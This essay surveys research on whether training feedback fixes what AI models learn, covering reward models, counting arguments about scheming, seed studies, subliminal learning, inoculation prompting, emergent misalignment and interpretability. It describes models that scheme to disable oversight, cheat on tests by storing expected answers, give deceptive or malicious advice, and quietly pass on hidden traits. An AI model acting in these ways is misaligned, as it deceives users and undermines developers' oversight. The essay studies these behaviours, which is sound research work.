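Graders often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score each one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. In the usual theory, the probability that a grader prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Graders would therefore choose the first answer about 88 per cent of the time whether the rewards were 3 and 1 or 103 and 101. This means that comparisons fix the rewards only up to an added constant for each prompt.

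Rafailov and colleagues show that this ambiguity does not change the best policy. Adding the same constant to every answer's reward multiplies all the terms in the formula for that policy by the same factor, which cancels. But the comparisons do not show whether the better answer was good. Graders who choose between two bad pieces of medical advice may produce the same data as graders who choose between two excellent ones.

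Human graders also disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which graders agreed 68 and 72 per cent of the time. The reward model has to turn these conflicting choices into a single set of rewards and estimate the rewards for answers that nobody has compared.

A more serious gap concerns prompts that never come up in training. The optimiser maximises an average over the training prompts, and the penalty covers only those prompts too, so the objective does not constrain what the model does on any others. A vocabulary of just 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ strings of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but even a billion graded prompts would cover a negligible share of those that make sense.

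In practice, feedback on one prompt affects the answers to others because the network uses the same weights for all of them. If graders reward polite refusals to explain how to pick a lock, the model may also refuse more questions about hacking, or about locks in general. Which of these happens depends on which prompts the network treats as similar, and not just on the feedback, much as a child's response to a new colour depends on what Quine called a quality space. A defender of the weak claim has to assume that the network groups prompts in a way close enough to ours, or that developers will find the important exceptions and grade them too.

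### What does Ana want?

Suppose an observer could see what an agent would do in every situation, so that no ungraded cases remained. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether the observer could then infer the agent's preferences. They had humans in mind, because some researchers hope AI systems will learn what people want by watching them.

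People do not always do what would best satisfy their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore explain behaviour with two components: a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and accounts for all the person's mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and many different pairs of reward function and planner produce the same actions.

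Imagine that Ana always takes the motorway to work. It is usually the fastest route, but on Fridays the traffic makes her late.

| What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To arrive early | Sensibly, except that she forgets about Friday traffic |
| To arrive late | In the same way, but always aiming at the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing | She takes the motorway whatever she wants |
| To be on the motorway | She always does what she wants most at that moment |

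All four explanations fit everything Ana does. Any preference fits if paired with a planner that ignores preferences and lists her actions.

One obvious way to decide between these explanations is to choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce Ana's behaviour. The last two explanations contain hardly anything else, so they are among the simplest. The first also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes, so it probably takes a longer program. The second is about as simple as the first, because reversing both the wants and the planner adds only a few instructions.

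Like other arguments from simplicity, the result has the weakness that program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and prove their results for languages that can briefly express operations such as "reverse this". Their claim that the sensible explanation is more complicated is a conjecture, supported by the many biases psychologists have found and by disagreement about what is rational. The problem of reversed preferences does not depend on this conjecture, because even if the sensible explanation were very simple, the version with reversed preferences would be nearly as simple.

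Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. The assumptions serve the same purpose as the principle of charity in Davidson and Lewis.

We can predict Ana's route without knowing which explanation is right. But a self-driving car designed to give her what she wants needs the right one, because acting on one of the explanations would get her to work late. Developers of an AI model have a further problem. They know the reward they used, but the model may have learned to pursue something else, and they see only a sample of its behaviour. Two explanations that both fit the sample may lead to different predictions about what the model will do next.

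### Motivations that earn the same reward

In 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioral selection model as a way to predict which motivations training will produce. It treats training as a process in which different tendencies within a model lead to different actions, and the optimiser strengthens the tendencies that lead to rewarded actions. Predicting a model's motivations therefore means working out which tendencies would do most to bring about their own selection, and so influence the model's behaviour after release.

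At least three kinds of motivation do well by this test.

| Motivation | Why training favours it | What it may lead to after release |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward, or selection itself, as a final goal | It aims at what the optimiser selects for | Finding new ways to get a high score, including unwelcome ones |
| Scheming: seeking power in order to achieve some other long-term goal | Scoring well is a way to reach release with more influence | Disabling oversight or taking control |
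| A collection of narrower goals that went with high scores | Each one earned reward, for example by flattering users | The same habits, but probably no ambitious new strategies |

If there is only one best way to behave in training, all three motivations lead to it, so the rewards cannot favour any of them. Which one the model learns then depends on priors, such as a bias towards the motivation that is easiest for the network to represent or closest to what it learned in pretraining. For the same reason, catching a model cheating on a programming test does not show why it cheated. It might have been seeking reward, carrying out a longer plan, or acting from a habit of making tests pass.

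In real training, however, different motivations may not earn exactly the same reward. A schemer has to work out that scoring well serves its plan, and this extra reasoning may reduce its reward. A model with a collection of narrow goals may fail on an unusual training task that a reward-seeker would handle well. If the tasks are varied enough, feedback could therefore slightly favour one motivation, though not necessarily the one developers want.

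A 2026 clarification acknowledged that the behavioral selection model leaves out processes that may matter more than selection. A capable AI may reflect on its goals and change them, and copies that communicate and remember may influence one another much as people do through culture. Culture and natural selection both strongly shape human motives. If culture comes to shape AI motives too, even a complete account of the feedback and the priors would describe only the motivations AI systems start with.

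### Characters from pretraining

The formula for the best policy includes the starting model but does not describe what is in it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offer a description in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a network has to model people to predict text well, because it cannot continue a story or an online argument without some representation of what the characters believe and want. In their account, pretraining thus supplies a large range of characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies users read.

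On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer. Suppose the network has to predict a programmer who might be careful, careless or malicious, and training rewards code with a security flaw that nobody asked for. Applying Bayes's rule to invented numbers gives the following probabilities.

| Programmer | Starting probability | Chance of adding the flaw | After one example | After two examples |
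|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 0.1% | 6% | 0.03% |
| Careless | 9% | 10% | 60% | 26% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 34% | 74% |

The examples are only about code, but a malicious programmer probably gives malicious advice on other subjects too. If the user had asked for flawed code and all three programmers were equally willing to write it, the probabilities would not change. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why training on insecure code can make a model harmful in general, and why the effect disappears when the prompts request such code. If they are right, a model can learn different things from the same rewarded output, depending on what the output implies about the character who produced it.

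Some of the evidence comes from behaviour that developers are unlikely to have rewarded. When given the beginning of a thought about its "secret goal", Claude Opus 4 continued with making paperclips, a familiar example from stories about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. These answers make sense if the Assistant draws on people and fictional machines in the pretraining text. But they show only that the model has learned such material, not that a persona controls everything it does.

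Marks and colleagues are unsure how much personas explain. At one extreme, the network only simulates the Assistant, and all its goal-directed behaviour belongs to that character. At the other, the network has goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. In between, training might add a simple mechanism that switches between personas. For example, a model trained to keep users talking might learn to try different characters until one held the user's attention, even though none of the characters had that aim.

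One experiment shows why the question is hard to settle. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was flipping a coin to choose the model's task. Heads meant a puzzle about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and with "tails" 1 per cent of the time. In many variations of the test, its underlying pretrained model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. A pure simulator should not have favoured either side, because the user was speaking. Training the Assistant had evidently also affected what the model wrote for the user.

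There are two reasons to expect personas to remain important. Later training may mostly bring out abilities the network already has, and adapting an existing character may be easier than building a new source of goals. Neither assumption is certain. Networks with random initial weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reward alone, with no human characters to draw on. In its summary of the *persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that they fully explain that behaviour or will stay as important with longer and more intensive training.

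### Do more dangerous goals make danger more likely?

If more bad goals than good ones fit the feedback, one might expect training to produce a bad one. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines this argument in the case of scheming. A model that scores well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as doing the task or getting the reward. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well now might help it gain power to pursue that goal later. There are therefore more kinds of high-scoring schemer than non-schemer, and what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument concludes that, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

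Carlsmith does not rely on this version, because the optimiser might favour one whole class of models over another. He compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner in a place with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Bob may still have gone to a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, which says that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think that training avoids it. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled". Overall, he puts the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model that is aware of its situation and was trained with the methods in use when he wrote.

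Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn anything. One of their examples is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of rules that fit the training data is 19,999 raised to the power of 99,999,008. Nearly all of these rules give wrong answers to nearly all the other problems, yet the network learned to answer new problems.

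Networks can represent rules that aren't sensible, so limits on what they can represent don't explain this either. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on others. These networks got almost every training example right but did no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training of the same kind of network found nearby settings that got 98.5 per cent of new examples right. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can learn almost nothing from counting possibilities, because everything depends on the network's actual bias. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

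Their example refutes any argument that counts every fitting rule equally, as the no-free-lunch theorems do. But a better argument could count settings of the network's weights instead of rules. Suppose a program consists of ten switches, and one rule needs only three in particular positions while another needs eight. Then 2⁷ = 128 programs implement the first rule and 2² = 4 implement the second. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, defenders of counting argue that simpler rules have more settings in much the same way, so a proper count predicts that networks will learn to add. A critic there asks what counting adds to the argument once simplicity determines how much each rule counts. Both sides would then have to show whether scheming is simple for a network, which they can't do by counting.

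A network that has only memorised its training data fails when given new problems of the same kind, but a schemer would pass, because it has a reason to do well whenever it thinks it is still being tested. The success of neural networks on new problems is therefore strong evidence against memorising but much weaker evidence against scheming.

Belrose and Pope also argue against the idea that a model has a definite inner goal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where the dots are nearly always flies, natural selection cannot favour one aim over the other. Fodor saw this as a problem for the theory of natural selection, but Belrose and Pope think it shows that there is no precise fact about the frog's goal. Like Quine on "gavagai", they see no need to choose between descriptions that fit the same behaviour. Belrose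 later said this was a fallback argument for readers who still thought that counting might work for goals.

The comparison with Quine has a limit, though. "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" can both fit everything a speaker would ever say, but "fly" and "black dot" predict different behaviour when someone flicks a pellet past the frog. Even someone who doubts that the frog has a precise goal may want to know what it will do then. The weak claim still holds if pellets are rare or harmless, but similar cases may be neither rare nor harmless for an AI system that developers deploy in unfamiliar settings.

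Carlsmith replied that if there is evidence that the optimiser's biases count against schemers, it would be worth making that argument directly. Belrose and Pope offer some evidence, noting that networks prefer functions whose output changes little when the input does, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a chance to escape. Carlsmith had also given reasons to doubt that models will scheme. Schemers have to do extra reasoning, and choosing a simpler goal would save them very little. If a model devotes 1 per cent of its capacity to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each takes up only a millionth of the total. These considerations make scheming less likely than a simple count suggests, but none includes a measurement that would justify a probability of 0.1 per cent instead of, say, 5 per cent.

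*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) also argues that the proportions of a space of possible AI goals depend on how one describes the space. Similarly, the chance that a random line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it is a third, a half or a quarter, depending on whether one randomly chooses the line's two ends, a point along a radius or the line's midpoint. One commenter replied that friendly goals would make up a tiny fraction of almost any reasonable space. The essay's author gives counting some weight as evidence, but answered with an example from biology. Of all the possible strands of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction might produce one with legs, yet evolution produced legs repeatedly because they were useful. The author argued that nobody yet knows how hard it is to design training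 that favours safe goals as reliably as evolution favoured legs.

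## Do models with the same training behaviour act alike in new situations?

Arguments about which goals fit the feedback leave open how much models that do equally well in training differ, but researchers can measure this. They train several models that differ in one respect, check that they score alike on familiar inputs, and then test them on unfamiliar ones.

### Same data, different random seed

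When a network is trained, a random number generator usually sets the initial values of new weights and the order of the examples. The seed is the number that starts the generator. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) measured how much the seed matters by fine-tuning 100 copies of BERT, which means training each copy further for one task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies began with the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the initial weights of a small final layer that gave the answer.

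On new sentences like those in training, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and any two copies gave the same answer 93 per cent of the time on average. A common shortcut is to answer yes whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs that swap the subject and object like this, the copies' scores ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

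The copies varied this much in only one of the test's six main categories. In that category, they seem to have learned different things rather than the same thing with varying success. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that copies relying on word overlap and copies using grammar lie in different regions of the space of weight settings, separated by settings that perform worse.

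English sentences contain too many clues for anyone to list all the rules that fit them, so Li, Kaufmann and colleagues used an artificial task in *"Twin Studies" of Factors in OOD Generalization* (2024). Their *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes the task more fully. They trained 270 small transformers to sort strings of brackets into valid and invalid. Every training example fitted both a counting rule, under which a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets, and a nesting rule, under which the brackets must also nest properly. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()", but only the counting rule accepts "())(".

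All 270 networks got at least 99 per cent of familiar strings right. On strings like "())(", most followed either the nesting rule or the counting rule quite consistently. Single-layer networks never learned nesting, while those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending partly on the seed. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that might seem to favour simple rules, pushed two-layer networks towards nesting and three-layer networks towards counting. Which rule is simpler seems to depend on the network, much as the simplicity of "grue" depends on one's vocabulary.

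A few single-layer networks accepted an unfamiliar string whenever it began with an opening bracket. They cannot have used this rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on the kind of string they were trained on. If so, testing them on that kind of string would never have revealed it.

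In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found a similar split with English questions. They trained networks with 50 different seeds on questions that fit both the first-auxiliary rule and the main-clause rule, and every network got all the familiar questions right. When the rest of the training text mixed sentences that encourage each rule, some runs settled at either 0 or 100 per cent on questions that separate the rules. Other runs kept swinging between the two, even though their scores on familiar questions stayed perfect.

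These networks are tiny, but full-sized models can swing in the same way during a single run. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues tested saved versions of OLMo 3, an openly released model with 32 billion weights. One test gave the model three subtraction or addition problems whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by "68 - 60". A model that continues the pattern answers 4, and one that does the arithmetic answers 8. OLMo 3 scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ten ordinary datasets changed smoothly throughout.

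Seeds also affect ordinary scores, which matters because many experiments compare one run with another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with different seeds. The scores varied roughly twice as much as the usual margin of error for a 1,000-question test, which was 3.4 percentage points.

### Passing on a preference through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything else, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal much more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found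 this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but not when the teacher and student had started from different random weights.

A toy network with two weights, *a* and *b*, helps explain the effect. Suppose that its score for "cat" is *a* + *b*, its score for a certain number is *a* + 2*b*, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to favour cats raises both weights to 1, which raises its cat score to 2 and, as a side effect, its number score to 3. The student's weights also start at 0, and it is trained only to match the teacher's number score. The optimiser changes each weight in proportion to its effect on that score, which gives *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 1.2. The student's cat score is now 1.8, although it was never trained on cats.

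In a real network, the effect of changing one weight depends on the others, so a network with different starting weights may link numbers and cats differently. If a second student's cat score were 2*a* − *b*, the same training would leave it at 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. Both students would match the teacher exactly on numbers, but only the first would gain a preference for cats.

When the student and teacher share starting weights, the student's preference cannot come out reversed in this example. Even if learning to like cats had lowered the teacher's number score, copying that lower score would still have raised the student's cat score, because the same link connects the two scores in both directions. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that a small enough step of imitation on any data cannot move a student with the same starting weights away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own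 training objective (described in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, 2026).

The theorem does not rule out the effect between models with different starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this possibility in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using versions of Pythia, a small open model. They compared students with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. All the versions below had the same design and were pretrained on the same text.

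| What teacher and student shared | Runs in which the student favoured the animal more than every control did | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the text, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A preference can pass between models with different starting weights, but the effect is usually small. With OLMo models, sharing pretraining text helped this transfer slightly more than sharing starting weights did.

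Part of the preference passes to the student through how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. The students still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the preference in Pythia, compared with 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. The teacher's preference for an animal had evidently changed which numbers it produced, and a student with similar links between numbers and animals could acquire the preference from them.

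Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is robust. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. In their tests, the effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instruction that a model receives before a conversation. One student named wolves 50 per cent of the time with the system prompt from its training, but only 13 per cent without it. Tang and colleagues did get the effect when training all of Pythia's weights, so it does not require LoRA, at least in a very small model.

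All these students copied a teacher's output. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether feedback alone could pass on a preference. The student wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge model that researchers had made to favour one animal scored them. The student never saw anything the judge wrote. Kim and Choi compared each student with a matching student whose judge favoured another animal. In 17 of 48 combinations of model, animal and material, the student showed a statistically reliable shift towards its judge's animal.

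The typical shift was very small. It changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent and hardly affected which animal the student named. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different family of models. But they also tried judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and in some cases the student's answers took on these traits. A developer who reads every scored answer would see nothing wrong with a list of syllables.

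### Same answers, different instructions

Researchers can also keep the training answers fixed and change the instructions that come with them. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in all capitals. For a second model, they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for the test. This model answered in English, often in all capitals. A model trained with a prompt about capitals instead answered in Spanish but not in all capitals.

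Tan and colleagues think the prompt already makes the model likely to answer in Spanish, so fine-tuning mostly changes its use of capitals. They tested this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They first trained it to associate an assistant called Alice with writing in capitals and one called Bob with speaking Spanish, and then fine-tuned it with prompts that relied on those associations. The prompts worked only after this initial training. The same fine-tuning data and prompts therefore had different effects depending on the model's earlier training.

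The method can also reduce cheating. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programs that pass a visible test by storing the expected answer. This taught the model to cheat, but it cheated less and solved more problems properly when the training prompts had asked for code that works only on the test. With two of the four prompts, the model was better at programming than it had been before this training, even though every program it trained on used the stored answer.

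Unrelated instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#" worked much worse, so the benefit did not come only from changing the prompt between training and testing. Wording can also matter a great deal. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was effective, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was much less so. Prompts that most strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training tended to prevent it best, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases.

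*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on documents saying that a certain kind of cheating is compatible with good behaviour. The model endorsed this view in direct questioning and in debate, but cheating still made its behaviour worse in other ways. Prompts that presented the cheating as good behaviour prevented this. So a model's stated beliefs may not predict how it will generalise from its next round of training.

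These models were trained on identical answers but different prompts, so their training data were not strictly the same. But a developer who judged the answers without seeing the prompts could not have predicted the difference between the models.

### Insecure code and old bird names

The best-known example of unexpected generalisation is the harm from training on insecure code, which Marks and colleagues explain with personas. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the models sometimes gave malicious advice or acted deceptively on questions unrelated to code. This did not happen with models trained on secure code, or with models trained on the same insecure code with prompts explaining that it was for teaching.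 Tan and colleagues regard the teaching prompts as a kind of inoculation.

Later work weakens this contrast. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which the teaching prompts reduced the effect without removing it, and whose own tests did not reliably distinguish the two conditions. It also cites an attempted replication with 12 open models, in which only two became misaligned consistently across seeds and misalignment appeared mostly in the largest models. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write insecure code" could still make inoculated models give malicious answers on other subjects, although the prompt had not appeared in training.

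Harmless behaviour can also spread beyond the task a model was trained on. Betley and colleagues later fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. They called such results weird generalization. The training data fit at least two hypotheses: use old names for birds, or write like someone from the nineteenth century. Most people would guess that the developer wanted only the first.

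In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove that some such side effect is hard to avoid when a model learns a few new examples through small changes to its weights. Their theorem uses a measure of overlap, which is high when every weight change that affects the new examples also affects the model's other answers. The average squared change in those other answers is at least proportional to the square of the overlap times the average squared change on the new examples. This generalises the link between cats and numbers. Keeping the weights close to their starting values does not remove the side effect. However, the guarantee weakens as the number of examples grows, and the researchers tested it only on linear and simple non-linear models. The theorem also does not specify what the side effect will be, so it could not have predicted the nineteenth-century behaviour.

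Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to predict where misalignment would appear. They ran each original model on the training data and on 822 test questions, and measured how much its internal representations of the two differed. After fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice, models gave the most malicious answers to the questions closest to the training data by this measure. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance from the training data and malicious answers averaged −0.73. This somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the figure comes from averages over groups of questions and from the layer of each network that gave the best result.

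The format of the data mattered as well as its content. Rewriting the same material in another format, such as turning bad medical advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 per cent on average. Li, Dai and colleagues conclude that the model has not switched to an evil persona, because a model told to be evil does not show this dependence on distance. This is good evidence against a complete switch, but the results fit equally well with the possibility that training might make a malicious persona more likely mainly in contexts that resemble the training data.

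### How much depends on the test questions

If misalignment depends on how close a question is to the training data, the choice of questions largely determines how misaligned a model appears. The original test for emergent misalignment had only eight main questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found fine-tuned models with the same score on those eight questions but different patterns of bad behaviour elsewhere. It proposes a 3,202-item replacement that measures eight kinds of behaviour separately and checks that the model has not just become less capable.

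A short test can also make a model look misaligned when it isn't. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small Qwen model appeared misaligned after fine-tuning on several harmless datasets. After reading the answers, the researchers concluded that the usual method counts several types of response that are not really examples of a model generalising from narrow training.

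The same difficulty arises with ordinary skills. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the task McCoy and colleagues had used, and tested them on seven other datasets. One version of OPT, a model with 30 billion weights, scored 86 per cent on one unfamiliar dataset and 49.7 per cent, no better than guessing, on another. After controlling for performance on the familiar data, scores on two new datasets were sometimes positively and sometimes negatively correlated, and the pattern differed between models. A developer who tests a model in one new situation therefore learns rather little about how it will behave in another.

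### When models do agree

Most of these experiments are designed to find disagreement, often with training data that two rules fit perfectly. Less contrived training often produces more agreement. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained language models with three seeds each and compared their knowledge of 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training conditions. Models trained with different seeds mostly agreed, and where they disagreed, they had usually not learned the phenomenon well.

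In Qin and colleagues' experiments, networks reliably learned the main-clause rule when the training text contained many different sentence structures, including enough clauses nested in the middle of others. With few structures, they memorised particular patterns instead. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same shift from memorising to generalising in several other tasks as the number of different training problems grew. This supports the weak claim that enough varied feedback determines, for practical purposes, what a model learns. But in Qin and colleagues' work, variety led networks to learn some general rule, and the kind of sentence determined which one, so variety alone does not ensure that a model learns the intended rule.

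Larger models also tend to behave more consistently. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), models of a given size often either solve a task reliably or fail completely, depending on the random seed, and the proportion that succeed rises with size. Wen and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent across datasets, though they still switched between strategies on harder tasks. Boglioni and colleagues found that SmolLM, a newer model with 3 billion weights, generalised more consistently than a similarly sized OPT model from 2022.

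Models can also agree on a generalisation that nobody intended. All 100 copies of BERT gave the same verdict on thousands of examples, including 526 that they all got wrong. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes an automated search for datasets that teach models something a person reading the data would not expect. Many of the datasets had the same side effect on models that the search had not used. So different models probably share many biases, including some that people do not have. Agreement between models helps predict what they will do, but it does not show that they learned what their developers meant to teach.

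Feedback often teaches models roughly what developers meant. Assistants usually respond sensibly to requests that no grader has scored. Good behaviour can also spread from narrow training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a small amount of harmless data can reverse the misalignment, even if the data are unrelated to alignment.

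### What is known about released models

None of the seed studies repeats the whole training of a leading assistant, which would cost far too much. They either train small networks from scratch or repeat only the fine-tuning of a larger one. In the studies of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, researchers took commercial models and trained them further on unusual data. These experiments show that a released model can generalise strangely after such training, but they don't measure how often developers' own training has this effect.

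Some demonstrations are even further from ordinary practice. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* first taught a model to behave differently depending on a formatting tag, then rewarded it for answering questions under one tag. Its performance on identical questions under the other tag fell to zero. The training had changed which of two existing policies the model used, without improving either. The researchers say their deliberately simple setup may not resemble natural failures, though a real model could in principle treat test conditions and everyday use as differently as this one treated the tags.

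Wen and colleagues come closest to an experiment on how a real model's starting point affects later training. They used their tests of generalisation to choose two saved versions of OLMo 3, one after 4.5 trillion tokens of pretraining and the other after 4.9 trillion, and gave both the same further training. After training on mathematics, the earlier version did much better on difficult science questions. After general training as an assistant, it was also much harder to trick into giving a harmful answer by supplying the answer's first few words. The researchers picked these two versions because they expected them to differ, so two versions chosen at random would probably differ less.

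## Can looking inside a model settle what its behaviour leaves open?

Researchers studying a neural network have evidence that Quine's linguist lacked. They can record its activations, the numbers its units pass from layer to layer as it processes text, and they can change these numbers to see what happens. These methods can reveal differences between networks that behave alike, and they can also help check a model's descriptions of itself.

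### Finding the subject inside a network

A network that continues "The keys to the cabinets" with "are" may be matching the verb to its subject or just to the nearest noun. Probing tests whether the activations contain the information it would need to use the subject:

1. Write many openings like "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinets", varying the number of each noun independently.
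2. Run them through the network and record one layer's activations just before the verb.
3. Train a small classifier, the probe, to predict from these activations whether the subject is singular or plural. The network itself stays the same.
4. Test the probe on openings with new nouns.

If a probe can predict the subject's number from a layer's activations, that layer carries information about number, which the model's choice of verb alone may not show. But the network may never use that information. A powerful probe might also learn to compute the number itself, so researchers check whether it can learn arbitrary labels just as well.

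Causal intervention tests whether the network uses the information a probe finds. In a common version, activation patching, a researcher runs the network on "The key to the cabinets" and stores an activation, then runs it on "The keys to the cabinets" with the stored activation in place of the original. If the network switches from "are" to "is", that activation affects the verb. A patch from "The locks to the cabinets" should leave "are" unchanged. A more precise intervention changes only the part of the activation that the probe relied on.

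Suppose two networks store whether each noun is singular or plural, but one uses the subject's number to choose the verb form and the other uses the nearest noun's.

| Test | Network that uses the subject | Network that uses the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|
| Verb after "The keys to the cabinets" | are | are |
| Probe for the subject's number | succeeds | succeeds |
| Verb after an intervention makes the subject singular | is | are |

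A better sentence, one beginning "The keys to the cabinet", would also have separated these two. Intervention matters most when no such sentence exists. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) argues that causal interventions, together with controlled training, could help to test hypotheses about competence. Dupre had doubted that language models could help to test such hypotheses.

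A probe or a single patch does not explain how the network computes its answer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, researchers therefore look for circuits, which are groups of connected components that together produce a behaviour.

### The clock and the pizza

On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add this way on a clock with 59 numbers. They concluded that networks with slightly different designs had learned different algorithms from the same data.

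Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. The clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the angles. For example, to add 8 and 6 on a 12-hour clock, it adds 240 degrees and 180 degrees. The total is 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2.

The pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two numbers instead. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7. The midpoint of 11 and 3, which also add up to 2, lies in the direction of 1. Since 1 and 7 are opposite each other, both midpoints are on the same line through the centre, and so is the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 2. Each possible answer has its own line, and the network works out which line the midpoint is closest to. This fails for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint is always the centre of the circle, whatever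 their sum. Networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing circles. With only one circle left, a pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and it always failed when the two numbers were certain distances apart. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent. A clock network with three circles got every sum right, and the distance between the numbers made no difference.

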